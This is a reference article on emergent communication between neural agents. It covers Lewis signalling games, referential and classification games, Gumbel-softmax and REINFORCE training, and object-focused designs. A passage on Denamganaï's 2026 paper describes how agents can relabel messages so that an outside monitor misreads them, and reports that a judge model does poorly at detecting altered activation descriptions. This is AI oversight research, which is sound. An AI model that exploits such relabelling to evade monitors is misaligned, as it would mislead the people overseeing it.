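# Object-focused referential games and classification games in emergent communication

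## How two networks play a referential game

Emergent communication is a branch of AI research that studies how artificial agents develop a shared code when they need one to solve a task together. The agents start with symbols that have no assigned meaning, and any meaning the symbols acquire comes from training. The standard experiment is the referential game. One neural network, the sender, sees an item (the target) and emits a message. A second network, the receiver, reads the message and tries to pick the target from a set of candidates that also includes wrong options, called distractors. In an object-focused game, the two networks see different views of the same thing. In a classification game, the receiver picks a class label instead of an item. Both are variants of the same basic design, which is based on a philosopher's model of convention.

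### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis published *Convention* in 1969 to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention, which W. V. Quine had attacked. Lewis began with a simple case, Paul Revere's lantern code, "one if by land, two if by sea." The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming but can only hang lanterns in the tower. Revere can prepare the defences but sees only the lanterns. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains that the sender, here the sexton, has a rule that maps states of the world to signs, and the receiver, here Revere, has a rule that maps signs to acts. Together the two rules map states to acts, and the payoffs depend on how well the act suits the state.

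*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) defines the game formally. Nature picks one of N states. The sender observes the state and sends one of N signals. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

Lewis calls a pair of rules that always produces the right act a signalling system. With three states and three signals, there are six signalling systems, because the sender can assign a different signal to each state in six ways and each assignment has one matching receiver rule. All six work equally well. Which one the players end up with depends on chance events in their history, and in this sense the meaning of a signal is purely conventional.

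The game also has worse equilibria. For example, if the sender sends signal 1 in every state, and the receiver ignores signals and always performs the act that suits the most probable state, neither player can gain by changing alone. This is an equilibrium, although no information passes between them. With three or more states there are also intermediate equilibria, in which the sender uses one signal for two states. Skyrms reports that a standard model of evolution, which is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning, almost always reaches a signalling system when there are two equally likely states. With three states, or with two states of unequal probability, it can get stuck at one of the poorer equilibria, even though the players' interests are perfectly shared.

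### One round between two networks

In the neural version the states become stimuli such as photographs, sentences or lists of attributes, and the acts become choices among candidates. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, set out a typical round. The sender's encoder turns the target t into a vector (a list of numbers), and a further part of the sender turns this vector into a message m, made of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The receiver has its own encoder, which turns each candidate cᵢ into a vector uᵢ, and a decoder, which turns the message into a vector z of the same length. The receiver scores each candidate by the dot product z · uᵢ: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

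p(cᵢ | m) = exp(z · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(z · uⱼ)

At test time the receiver picks the candidate with the highest probability, and a correct pick counts as a win for both networks. Training uses a finer measure than win or lose, the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(t | m)

The loss is close to zero when the receiver puts nearly all its probability on the target, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Current work keeps this form. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) changes it only by dividing each score by a temperature, a number that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match.

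In an invented example, the candidates are a dog (the target), a fox and a truck, and the receiver decodes the sender's message as the vector z = (1.5, 0.5).

| Candidate | Vector | Dot product with z | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (target) | (2, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| Fox | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| Truck | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

The receiver picks the dog, and both networks win. The loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. Random guessing among three candidates would give a loss of 1.10. A message that decoded to (0.5, 1.5) would reverse the scores, so the receiver would pick the truck and the loss would be 2.41.

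Training can still reduce the loss after a win. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is the probability-weighted average of the candidate vectors minus the target's vector, here (1.575, 0.425) − (2, 0) = (−0.425, 0.425). With a step size of 1, subtracting this derivative from z moves it to (1.925, 0.075), which raises the dog's probability to 0.85 and cuts the loss to 0.17. A real system adjusts the weights that produce the vectors rather than the vectors themselves, but it still pushes z towards the target and away from distractors that scored well.

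Two early experiments set the pattern for much of the later work. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used photographs of 463 everyday concepts such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, the sender saw two images of different concepts, knew which was the target, and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the same two images in random order, so a symbol meaning "the first one" would have been useless. After 50,000 training games, the pairs of networks won 99 or 100 percent of test rounds.

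*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) made the task much harder. The receiver had to pick the target from among 127 distractors, which lowers the chance of a lucky guess from one half to less than one percent. The sender saw only the target and could send a string of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. One of the models still found the right image about 96 percent of the time. Training used a hinge loss instead of cross-entropy, so each distractor added a penalty unless its score was at least 1 below the target's.

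### Training through discrete symbols

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. This is routine for the receiver, because every step from the message to the loss is a smooth function. The sender is harder to train because it outputs a discrete symbol. A tiny change in its weights usually leaves the symbol the same, so the derivative is zero. At the rare points where the symbol changes, the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. The error signal therefore can't pass back through the message to the sender. Researchers usually get around this in one of three ways.

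**REINFORCE** is a reinforcement learning method that trains the sender without differentiating through the message. The sender samples a message, and training makes that message more or less probable depending on how well the round went. The gradient estimate is the loss for the sampled message multiplied by the gradient of log p(m | t), the log-probability that the sender gave it. The estimates are noisy because one sample gives little information about an enormous space of possible messages. Havrylov and Titov subtracted a running average of the reward to reduce the noise. Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded a win with 1 and a loss with 0, whereas Samiei and colleagues rewarded the sender with the negative of the receiver's cross-entropy, which is higher for a near miss than for a worse error.

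**The Gumbel-softmax relaxation** replaces the hard choice of a symbol with a soft blend of all of them. Random noise gₖ goes onto the log-probability of each symbol, and a softmax with temperature τ gives symbol k the weight

wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)

As τ falls towards zero, the blend approaches a single symbol. But a blend can carry far more information than a symbol, and Havrylov and Titov saw success drop by up to 20 percent when they switched to real symbols at test time. They preferred the "straight-through" version, which sends the real symbol in the forward pass and uses the derivative of the blend in the backward pass. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, although it did better when messages were one symbol long. Gumbel-softmax has since become standard, and *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes a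 discrimination game trained this way as about as "vanilla" as any in the literature.

**Quantization** lets the sender produce ordinary decimal numbers and then rounds each one to the nearest of a few fixed levels, which serve as the symbols. Rounding has a zero derivative too, so Carmeli and colleagues either rounded only after training or ignored the rounding step when computing gradients. In their four games, quantized messages did as well as unrounded ones and far better than Gumbel-softmax. This was partly because one quantized word typically held 100 symbols, while a Gumbel-softmax word holds only one. But Gumbel-softmax also did worse when it had a million possible multi-word messages for 10,000 objects, which Carmeli and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of optimising recurrent networks with discrete messages. The methods can also be combined, as in Samiei and colleagues' sender,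 which takes its symbols from a learned codebook of vectors and trains with REINFORCE once it has a partner.

### Variations on the basic round

The two founding experiments differ in what the sender sees. In the terms of *ReferentialGym*, Denamganaï and Walker's (2020) catalogue of the variants, Lazaridou and colleagues' game has full observability because the sender sees the distractors as well as the target. Havrylov and Titov's has partial observability because the sender sees only the target. A sender that must pick out a red square beside a blue one can leave out the shape and send "red", but a sender that sees only the red square cannot know whether colour will distinguish it from the distractors. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, Denamganaï (2026) generalises this point, arguing that under partial observability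 a message distinguishes the target from particular distractors only if it distinguishes the target from the whole distribution they come from.

Games also differ in what the receiver must produce. All the games described so far are discriminative, meaning that the receiver chooses among candidates. In a generative game, the receiver has no candidates and must reconstruct the target from the message alone. The loss is the distance between the target and the reconstruction. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses a generative game in which the receiver reconstructs an image from the message.

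It is less clear how deeply the generative and discriminative games differ. Denamganaï and Walker treat the generative game as a discriminative one with every possible stimulus as a candidate. That fits a receiver that names attribute values, where each answer is right or wrong. It fits less well when the loss is a distance, because reconstructing a near neighbour of the target adds almost nothing to the loss, while picking that neighbour in a discriminative game loses the round. The later paper by Denamganaï relies on this difference. No other stimulus appears in the generative objective, so training does not favour messages that rule other stimuli out.

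*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) also describes multi-step games, where the receiver may ask for more information before choosing, and multi-modal games, where one player sees images and the other sees text.

In every variant, the channel limits how much information a message can carry. With an alphabet of V symbols and messages of exactly L symbols, the channel capacity is V to the power L possible messages. Carmeli and colleagues' synthetic objects have four attributes with ten values each, which makes 10,000 objects. Giving each its own message takes four symbols from an alphabet of ten, or fourteen from an alphabet of two. Because length is the exponent, lengthening messages generally increases capacity faster than enlarging the alphabet. Consistent with this, accuracy on the game with these objects reached its maximum at every alphabet size tested, down to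 two, when words had 50 symbols and rounding was used during training.

Some experiments require at least as many possible messages as objects, and the software in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization in a Referential Game* (2026) rejects any configuration with fewer. Havrylov and Titov's channel allowed 10,000¹⁴, or 10⁵⁶, full-length messages for a collection of tens of thousands of images. However, a pair of networks can win using only a small fraction of the channel's capacity.

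### Why researchers study these games, and what a high score leaves open

Researchers study emergent communication for different reasons. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) describe early work that tried to explain how human language began, and later work, growing quickly from about 2016, that aims to build agents that can communicate with each other and eventually with people. For most of these aims, researchers hope that the learned codes will resemble human language. In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) describe this resemblance as common to most of the field's goals, but they found many papers on single properties of language and none that had pursued the resemblance as a whole.

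More recently, agents built on large language models have played the game. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), they play 200 rounds with four candidates in each, so guessing wins a quarter of the time. These agents already know a human language, and experimenters may have to stop them from using it. The frozen-model experiment scrambles the symbols for objects and messages into two separate sets, so the sender cannot copy the object's symbols into its message.

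A high success rate does not show that the symbols have sensible meanings, and two senders with nearly the same rate can use very different codes. Lazaridou and colleagues compared two sender designs. The "informed" sender, which combines the two images feature by feature, used up to 58 different symbols and won every test round. The other, a generic network, won 99 percent of rounds with only two symbols, although the pictures showed 463 concepts. Two symbols are enough because the sender sees both images and only has to convey one distinction between them. Here the symbols seemed to roughly separate living from non-living things.

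A more basic obstacle was already present in Lewis's game. If the sender swaps its signals and the receiver swaps them back, every payoff stays the same. Denamganaï proves the corresponding result for generative games, where the sender can consistently relabel its messages and the receiver can undo the relabelling without changing any reconstruction score. An outsider who reads the relabelled messages at face value, however, reads different claims.

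The same paper tests how much an outsider can learn in practice from natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models in which one describes a language model's internal activations in English and the other rebuilds the activations from the description. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, monitors using the descriptions or the activations were fairly good at telling which conversation an account referred to, closing 58 to 74 percent of the gap between an uninformed baseline and a perfect ranking. Denamganaï then tested whether a language-model judge could tell the true account of a conversation from fluent versions with one or two claims altered. The judge closed only 12 percent of the gap when it read the descriptions, but at least 92 percent when it read the conversation's transcript.

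## What makes a referential game object-focused

In the main versions of both founding experiments, the receiver's candidates included the exact photograph the sender had seen. The sender can then win without conveying what the photograph shows. For example, it can report that the top left corner is dark, and the receiver can pick the candidate that matches.

To see how well this shortcut can work, suppose there is one distractor and half of all photographs have a dark corner, regardless of subject. A one-bit message about the corner wins 75 percent of rounds, because the receiver picks correctly when the two corners differ and has to guess when they match. If the receiver instead gets a different photograph of the same object, its corner is unrelated to the sender's, so the message is useless and success falls to 50 percent. If half of the objects are animals, a one-bit message for "animal"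 or "not animal" wins about 75 percent of rounds in both games.

### The distinction and its history

Denamganaï and Walker introduced the terms "stimulus-focused" and "object-focused" in 2020. In a stimulus-focused game, the sender and receiver perceive the same stimuli, and the receiver must find the exact one that the sender saw. In an object-focused game, they have different viewpoints, and the receiver must recognise the object from whichever viewpoint it gets. This is considerably harder because the networks must learn to match different views of an object as well as agree on a code. The nomenclature lists only one object-focused experiment, from *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018). It omits a 2016 variant by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni in which the two networks saw different photographs of the same concept.

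Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2022), in *Meta-Referential Games to Learn Compositional Learning Behaviours*, later replaced this pair of terms with "stimulus-centric" and "object-centric". They also treated Mu and Goodman's (2021) "concept game" as another name for the object-centric game. Denamganaï, in the 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders, returned to "object-focused" and described the concept game more exactly, as an object-focused game with several targets at once.

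The 2020 nomenclature also includes a more abstract reading, in which the receiver's job is to recognise the meaning behind a stimulus. Photographs of two different dogs can then count as two views of one object, "dog". Denamganaï and Walker wrote that this reading opens up many uses of referential games for classification tasks.

Their software, also called ReferentialGym, implements this reading. The user supplies a labelled image dataset and sets the game's options, such as how to choose distractors. The software wraps the dataset in code that draws the stimuli for each round. In an object-focused game, this code treats all images with the same label as views of one object, so the sender can get one photograph of a dog while the receiver's candidates include a different one. The rules for drawing distractors can also use the labels. The labels therefore determine which answer is correct,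 but neither network has to read or produce a label.

This arrangement works with any image classification dataset, and the dataset's labels determine what counts as the same object. Photographs of a poodle and a terrier show the same object if the labels are species, but they can be target and distractor if the labels are breeds.

### Two views and a matching function

Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, wrote down a definition that fits all of these cases. Apart from the set of possible messages, it has four parts:

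- O is a set of objects, such as species of mammal.
- O_S is the set of views that the sender can get.
- O_R is the set of views that the receiver can get.
- s* is a function that takes one view from each set and returns 1 if they belong to the same object and 0 otherwise.

Each round starts with a randomly chosen object o, and the sender gets a view drawn from its views, o_s. The receiver gets views from O_R, reads the sender's message and chooses one of the views, ô_r. The pair wins if s*(o_s, ô_r) = 1. Neither network receives o itself.

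A stimulus-focused game is the special case where O_S and O_R are the same set and s* returns 1 only for identical stimuli. A class-level game can also use one set for both networks, but there s* returns 1 for any two stimuli with the same label. Both rules are equivalence relations, so they divide the stimuli into groups whose members count as the same. Under the identity rule each stimulus forms its own group, while under the class rule all the dogs belong to one group. In a class-level game the message only needs to convey the group, but also conveying the lighting or the dog's position doesn't lower the score as long as the receiver can ignore the extra information.

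Some correspondences don't sort anything into groups. In the oversight game that Denamganaï describes, the sender's stimulus is a language model's internal activation and the receiver's candidates are statements about it. Many statements are true of one activation, and a statement such as "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. If the game accepted any true statement, an uninformative one like this would always count as correct. Denamganaï restores the groups by treating statements that entail each other as one object.

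The 2020 nomenclature classifies Evtimova and colleagues' game as "stimulus-focused" and treats the difference between pictures and text as a separate feature. This classification is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because the sender sees a picture and the receiver sees only text. The sender's stimulus is therefore never among the candidates, and the receiver has to recognise the animal from a different kind of evidence.

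### How the two views can differ

The most literal difference is the position of the camera. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), a speaker and a listener occupy the same 3D scene, looking in almost the same direction in some scenes and in roughly opposite directions in others. The speaker gets its own view, the possible referents and the index of the target, and produces a description. The listener reads the description and tries to pick the target from its own view. The target is one particular object in the scene, so picking an identical-looking object beside it would be wrong, though it would be correct in a class-level game.

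In *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023) allow any single factor that varies in the data, not only camera angle, to differ between the two networks' images while all the other factors stay the same. They call this factor the "object-centric latent axis". Their 250 images combine five shapes, five colours and ten viewpoints, and they chose viewpoint as the axis. If they had chosen colour, a red box and a blue box would count as the same object, and a message about colour would not help identify it.

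This precision requires the experimenter to know and control the factors, which is easy with rendered shapes but rarely possible with photographs. The two networks in this experiment also shared one visual module, because they learned from fewer examples that way in preliminary tests. They received different images but processed them identically, so they hardly represented two agents with separate bodies.

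Two pictures of the same class, such as two different dogs, can differ in size, colour, pose and background all at once. The networks have to discover what the pictures have in common, which may or may not be the category that the label names.

The views can also come from different senses and share no raw features, like a picture of a dog and a recording of a bark. Or both views can be text. Denamganaï treats a meaning as the object and each wording of it as a viewpoint, so a receiver that has recognised the object should give every paraphrase the same score.

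### Choi and colleagues' yes/no game

Choi and colleagues distinguish an image (the pixels) from an object (what the pixels depict). They used a physics simulator to render 40 types of object, combining eight colours with five shapes (box, sphere, cylinder, capsule and ellipsoid). Each type has 100 images in which the object's position varies, which changes its apparent size and orientation. The sender gets one image and describes it with up to 20 symbols from an alphabet of five. The receiver also gets one image and must decide whether it shows the same type of object. Even when the types match, the two images are very likely to differ.

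Denamganaï and Walker call the form with a single candidate "descriptive-only". A receiver with several candidates can choose the best match even if the message is vague, but a receiver with one must decide whether the match is good enough, which requires a threshold. Denamganaï shows that the threshold is unnecessary when the candidates are statements, because asking whether a statement is true is equivalent to asking which is true, the statement or its negation, and that is an ordinary game with one distractor. A picture of a red box has no negation, so this doesn't work for pictures. Denamganaï and colleagues' 2022 benchmark uses an intermediate form, in which the receiver sees several candidates but can answer that none of them matches.

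Choi and colleagues trained their agents with the obverter technique, adapted from simulations that Batali published in 1998. The speaker assumes that the listener interprets messages as it does, so it chooses the message that it would itself understand best. Each agent has a single network that reads an image and a message and outputs a number ŷ between 0 and 1, its confidence that the two match. To speak, the agent freezes its weights, tries each of the five symbols as the first symbol of the message, and keeps the one that gives the highest ŷ for its own image. It adds more symbols in the same way until ŷ passes 0.95 or the message reaches 20 symbols. The listener then reads the message alongside its own image, and training adjusts only the listener's weights, using the cross-entropy between its ŷ and the right answer. The agents swap roles after every 20 batches of 50 images, and training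 runs for 20,000 such rounds.

No error signal has to pass back through the message, so the difficulty with discrete symbols doesn't arise. But both agents need the same architecture and the same task. Choi and colleagues concluded that obverter agents couldn't play a game in which the speaker sees one image and the listener sees several. Denamganaï and colleagues later wrote a version for several candidates, which gives each candidate a "same" score and adds an averaged score for "none of these". However, their 2023 experiments also used only one candidate.

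How agents play a yes/no game depends on how often the right answer is yes. In early trials, Choi and colleagues paired objects at random, and the agents described colours and ignored shapes. Their explanation is that a listener that says yes to every colour match is right for 36 of the 40 objects it might see, or 90 percent. Accuracy did stall between 90 and 92 percent. But the explanation seems incomplete, because a listener that always said no would be right for 39 of the 40. Saying yes to every colour match is more accurate than that only if matching pairs are more common than they would be under uniform random pairing.

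The main experiments used a fixed mixture of pairs. A quarter had the same colour and shape, 30 percent shared only the shape, 20 percent shared only the colour, and the rest were random. With this mixture, a listener that always answers no is right about 75 percent of the time, and one that uses only colour is right 77.5 percent of the time.

Training accuracy eventually reached 98.0 percent, but the messages changed far more than the accuracy did. At round 6,940 the agents were already right 93.1 percent of the time, yet each had 40 to 80 names for every type of object, and the two agents had no names in common. Choi and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents were responding to pixel-level differences between images of the same type. By round 16,760 each type had one to four names, and the two agents mostly used the same ones. The object-focused design did not reward describing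 the particular image, but the agents could still win most rounds while describing it.

The later messages had a rough grammar. Messages for red objects ended in c or e, and the number of a's before that ending depended on the shape: four for a box, three for a cylinder, two for a sphere, one for a capsule and none for an ellipsoid. For four of the other colours, the agents used b's instead of a's. The pattern had exceptions, and the agents used the same message for blue boxes and cyan cylinders, so the listener sometimes confused them.

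In a separate test on all 1,600 pairings of object types, the agents averaged 95.4 percent accuracy. A listener that always said no would score 97.5 percent, because only 40 of the pairings match. The test on unseen objects is more informative because the paper reports the matching pairs separately. Choi and colleagues trained agents without five of the 40 types (blue box, red sphere, white cylinder, grey capsule and yellow ellipsoid), then gave one of these to the speaker and each of the 40 types in turn to the listener. Accuracy ranged from 91 to 97 percent, again below the score for always saying no. But when both agents got the same unseen type, the listener recognised the match in 47 of 50 trials (94 percent). The overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 93 percent of mismatches, and a listener that always gave the same answer could not do both. The unseen types were new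 combinations of familiar colours and shapes, so the test does not show how the agents would handle a shape they had never seen.

### Pictures, descriptions and sounds

Evtimova and colleagues gave the sender photographs of mammals and the receiver short dictionary descriptions, averaging about nine words. They trained on 60 species with 550 photographs each. The receiver saw the descriptions of all the species at once. The agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns, and the receiver decided when to stop and answer. In the main tests, each message was a string of up to 32 bits. They mixed pictures with text partly to prevent the sender from copying part of its input, such as a pixel value, which a receiver that has only words couldn't use.

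On new photographs of the 60 familiar species, the receiver's first choice was right 86.0 percent of the time, and the right species was among its top six choices 96.6 percent of the time. Evtimova and colleagues preferred the looser measure because it doesn't overpenalise confusions between similar animals such as kangaroos and wallabies. For ten unseen mammals, the right description was among the receiver's top seven of 70 at most 45 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. For ten kinds of insect, the figure was 16.9 percent, which rose to 27.4 percent when the receiver could weight individual words in the descriptions. The 45 percent suggests that the messages conveyed some properties that different mammals share, because a code that only named each familiar species would not help with a new one. The drop from 96.6 percent suggests that much of the code was specific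 to the training species.

Wider messages helped with the unseen mammals but made no clear difference for the familiar ones. Conversations ran longer for species that a separate image classifier scored lower on, with a correlation of −0.81 between the classifier's score and the number of turns. To check that the sender was learning to communicate, Evtimova and colleagues froze it at its random starting weights and trained only the receiver. The pair still improved but did far worse than a pair trained together.

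In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) replaced the text with sound. Their sender receives a sound clip and their receiver chooses among pictures, and they compare this pair with one in which both networks receive sounds. Their artificial dataset has six classes of shape, each with its own type of waveform. A more realistic dataset combines existing collections of photographs and recordings, but matches them loosely, pairing pictures of wolves with recordings of barking dogs. Pitzer and Mihai didn't consider this a problem, and it isn't one for training, because the experimenter decides what counts as a match.

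| Bits per message | Accuracy, sound to picture | Accuracy, sound to sound | Receiver's uncertainty, sound to picture | Receiver's uncertainty, sound to sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 70% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 81% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 83% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 85% | 87% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Pitzer and Mihai conclude that networks with different senses need longer messages. The accuracy figures support this mainly at five bits, where the gap is 17 points. A lack of messages can't explain that gap, because five bits allow 32 messages and there are only six classes. At ten bits and above, the gap is never more than two points, and the sound-only pair did worse with ten bits than with five, so some of the variation is probably noise. The receiver's uncertainty is measured by the entropy of its choice, which is higher when it spreads its probability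 over more candidates. This entropy is higher for the mixed pair at every length, which is better evidence that different senses make the messages harder to decode.

The messages also included details that the receiver didn't need. Each artificial clip had a randomly chosen frequency unrelated to its class, yet clips with low frequencies tended to produce similar messages. This pattern was weaker but still present when the receiver saw pictures. Flipping the bits that varied from message to message barely affected accuracy, especially for the mixed pair, whereas flipping the stable bits reduced it sharply. So the stable bits seem to have encoded the class, while some of the others may have encoded the particular sound. As in the middle of Choi and colleagues' training, different views made the extra detail useless but didn't remove it.

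The code also worked only between agents that had trained together. When Pitzer and Mihai took a sender trained with a picture receiver and paired it with a receiver trained on sounds, accuracy was 9.2 percent, no better than guessing. It rose to 53.3 percent after two passes of further training and to 84.2 percent after 100. Over the same 100 passes, the sender's accuracy with its original partner fell from 82.5 to 71.2 percent.

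### Attribute vectors that papers call "objects"

Some papers use the word "object" even though their games are stimulus-focused. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) refers to a "target object" and "distractor objects", but the listener sees the same target as the speaker. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), an object is a vector of 12 numbers, eight for colour and four for shape, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros everywhere else. The speaker sees one vector, and the listener must find the identical one among five candidates. *It's About Time* (2023) also represents objects as attribute vectors and passes the target itself to the receiver.

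Each of the 32 combinations of colour and shape has exactly one vector, so recognising the object and finding the exact stimulus are the same task. Success in such a game therefore can't show whether the networks would recognise an object from another view.

"Object-focused" can also be read more loosely to mean any game about single things rather than scenes or sets. The main version of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni's 2016 game would then qualify, although it is stimulus-focused. "Object-centric" can also confuse readers, because in computer vision it usually describes networks that divide a scene into separate objects. The reliable test is whether the sender's own input appears among the receiver's candidates.

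Vectors can be used in an object-focused game if many different vectors represent the same meaning. In their 2022 benchmark, Denamganaï and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into as many sections as an attribute has values. With four values, for example, the third covers the section from 0 to 0.5. For each attribute of a stimulus, the program draws a random number from a bell curve centred somewhere in the section for that attribute's value. The speaker might get 0.21 and the listener 0.34 for the same value. A message that repeated the speaker's exact number would then not help the listener, which has to work out where one value ends and the next begins.

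## What a classification game is, and how far it matches a referential game

The receiver in an object-focused game gets a view of the object, but in a classification game it usually gets a list of class labels instead.

### Samples and labels

Carmeli and colleagues define each item in a classification game as a pair o = (o_s, o_r), where o_s is a sample and o_r is its label. The sender gets the sample, and the receiver chooses from a set of candidate labels. The networks win if the receiver picks the label of the sender's sample. Every sample is different, but many samples can share a label.

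Carmeli and colleagues ran their experiment on Banking77, a collection of about 10,000 customer queries to a bank's online support system. Each query has one of 77 labels for what the customer wants. For example, "Where is my new card?" and "My card still hasn't come" might share the label "card arrival". They also used these sentences in a referential game, in which the receiver had to find the exact sentence.

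Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) had already used a simpler version of the classification game in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*. Their sender sees an image of two handwritten digits side by side and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The receiver gets only this symbol and outputs a probability for each class. The researchers grouped the 100 possible two-digit sequences, from 00 to 99, into between 2 and 100 classes of equal size. With 20 classes, each class covers five sequences.

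This version is closer to Lewis's signalling game than the usual referential game is, because the receiver sees only the signal and chooses from a fixed list of options. The main difference is that Lewis's simplest games pair each state with its own act, whereas in a classification game many samples share the same right answer.

### Copying the target, and counting the messages

Carmeli and colleagues point out that a referential game can have a trivial solution. If both networks use the same encoder and a message can hold a whole vector of decimal numbers, the sender can send the target's encoding unchanged, and the receiver only has to find the candidate with the same encoding. Their referential game with sentences came close to these conditions, because both networks encoded the sentences with the same frozen language model.

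The shortcut also depends on how the receiver compares vectors. In the earlier example, the dog's vector was (2, 0), the fox's (1, 1) and the truck's (0, 2). If the sender copies the fox's vector, all three candidates get a dot product of 2 and the receiver has to guess. Copying works reliably if all encodings have the same length or if the receiver measures distance rather than taking dot products.

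In a classification game, the receiver has no copy of the sample to find. The sender can still send its encoding, but the receiver must learn which encodings go with which label, which is most of what an ordinary classifier does. Carmeli and colleagues therefore expected easier training to be the only advantage of continuous messages in this game.

An object-focused game blocks the shortcut too. When the sender gets a poodle and the matching candidate is a terrier, a copy of the poodle's encoding wins only if the shared encoder already places the terrier closer to the poodle than any distractor. So whether copying works distinguishes stimulus-focused games from all the others, rather than referential games from classification games.

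Carmeli and colleagues also contrast the two games by the number of messages they need. A classification game needs only one message per class, so 77 messages are enough for Banking77, while telling all of its sentences apart takes about 10,000. These are minimums, and even in the classification game their quantized sender used a different message for nearly every test sentence. The class-level referential game is like the classification game in this respect too, because it also needs only one message per class.

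### One definition for all the games

The following definition is this reference's own synthesis, although its parts come from published work. A game consists of three choices:

- an equivalence relation, which sorts the stimuli into groups;
- a representative, which is what the receiver gets for each candidate group;
- a rule for drawing candidates, which always include the target's group once, along with some other groups.

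The sender gets a stimulus x and sends a message. The networks win if the receiver picks the representative of x's group.

| Game | Two stimuli count as the same if they | Representative of each candidate group |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-focused | are identical | The stimulus itself |
| Object-focused | show the same object | Another view of the object |
| Class-level | belong to the same class | Another member of the class |
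| Classification | belong to the same class | The label of the class |

The class-level game and the classification game use the same equivalence relation and differ only in what represents each class. Existing accounts already treat the representative as something the experimenter can vary. One design decision that Peters and colleagues list is whether the receiver gets the sender's original sample or only a similar one. Denamganaï's definition of a multi-modal game also allows labels as candidates, since it lets the candidates come from a different space than the stimuli and requires only a correspondence between the two.

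The change of representative alters one term in the receiver's formula. In a referential game, candidate i's score is z · uᵢ, the dot product of the decoded message and the candidate's encoding. In a classification game, each label y can have its own vector w_y instead:

p(y | m) = exp(z · w_y) / Σₖ exp(z · wₖ)

The receiver computes uᵢ from a stimulus, whereas w_y is a list of numbers that training adjusts directly. An ordinary neural image classifier likewise turns an image into a vector, takes its dot product with one learned vector per class, and applies a softmax. A classification game of this kind is therefore a softmax classifier with a message in the middle. Carmeli and colleagues' networks were also about as accurate on Banking77 as the best classifiers of the time.

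The sender's protocol also sorts the stimuli into groups. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) treats all inputs that lead to the same message as equivalent with respect to the protocol. If any two of the game's groups can appear together as target and distractor, the players can succeed every time only if each message covers stimuli from just one of the game's groups. The sender then needs at least one message for each of these groups, and can use more if the receiver understands them all.

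### An example with twelve stimuli

Suppose there are three classes (dogs, foxes and trucks), with two individuals in each class and two photographs of each individual, one from the front and one from the side. Suppose also that these 12 stimuli are equally likely and that every group is a candidate in every round.

| Game | Candidates | Messages that suffice for perfect play | Best success rate with three messages |
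|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-focused | All 12 photographs | 12 | 25% |
| Object-focused | One photograph of each of the 6 individuals | 6 | 50% |
| Class-level | One photograph from each of the 3 classes | 3 | 100% |
| Classification | The 3 labels | 3 | 100% |

The last column reflects that the receiver can do no better than choose one group for each message. Three messages can therefore lead to the right answer for only three of the 12 photographs, or three of the six individuals.

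A sender with six messages, one for each individual, would win every round of the object-focused, class-level and classification games. It would win half the rounds of the stimulus-focused game, because the receiver would have to guess between the front and side views. A sender with two messages, "front" and "side", would raise the success rate in the stimulus-focused game from 8 to 17 percent. Its messages would not help in the other three games, because each message would apply equally to every individual and every class.

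With fewer candidates, smaller codes can do better, because two stimuli that share a message are less likely to appear together.

### When a class-level game amounts to classification

In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) built a game in which the sender communicates by drawing 20 straight lines. The photographs come from STL-10, a dataset with ten classes. In a class-level variant, the matching candidate is a different photograph of the same class as the sender's, and there is one distractor from each of the other nine classes.

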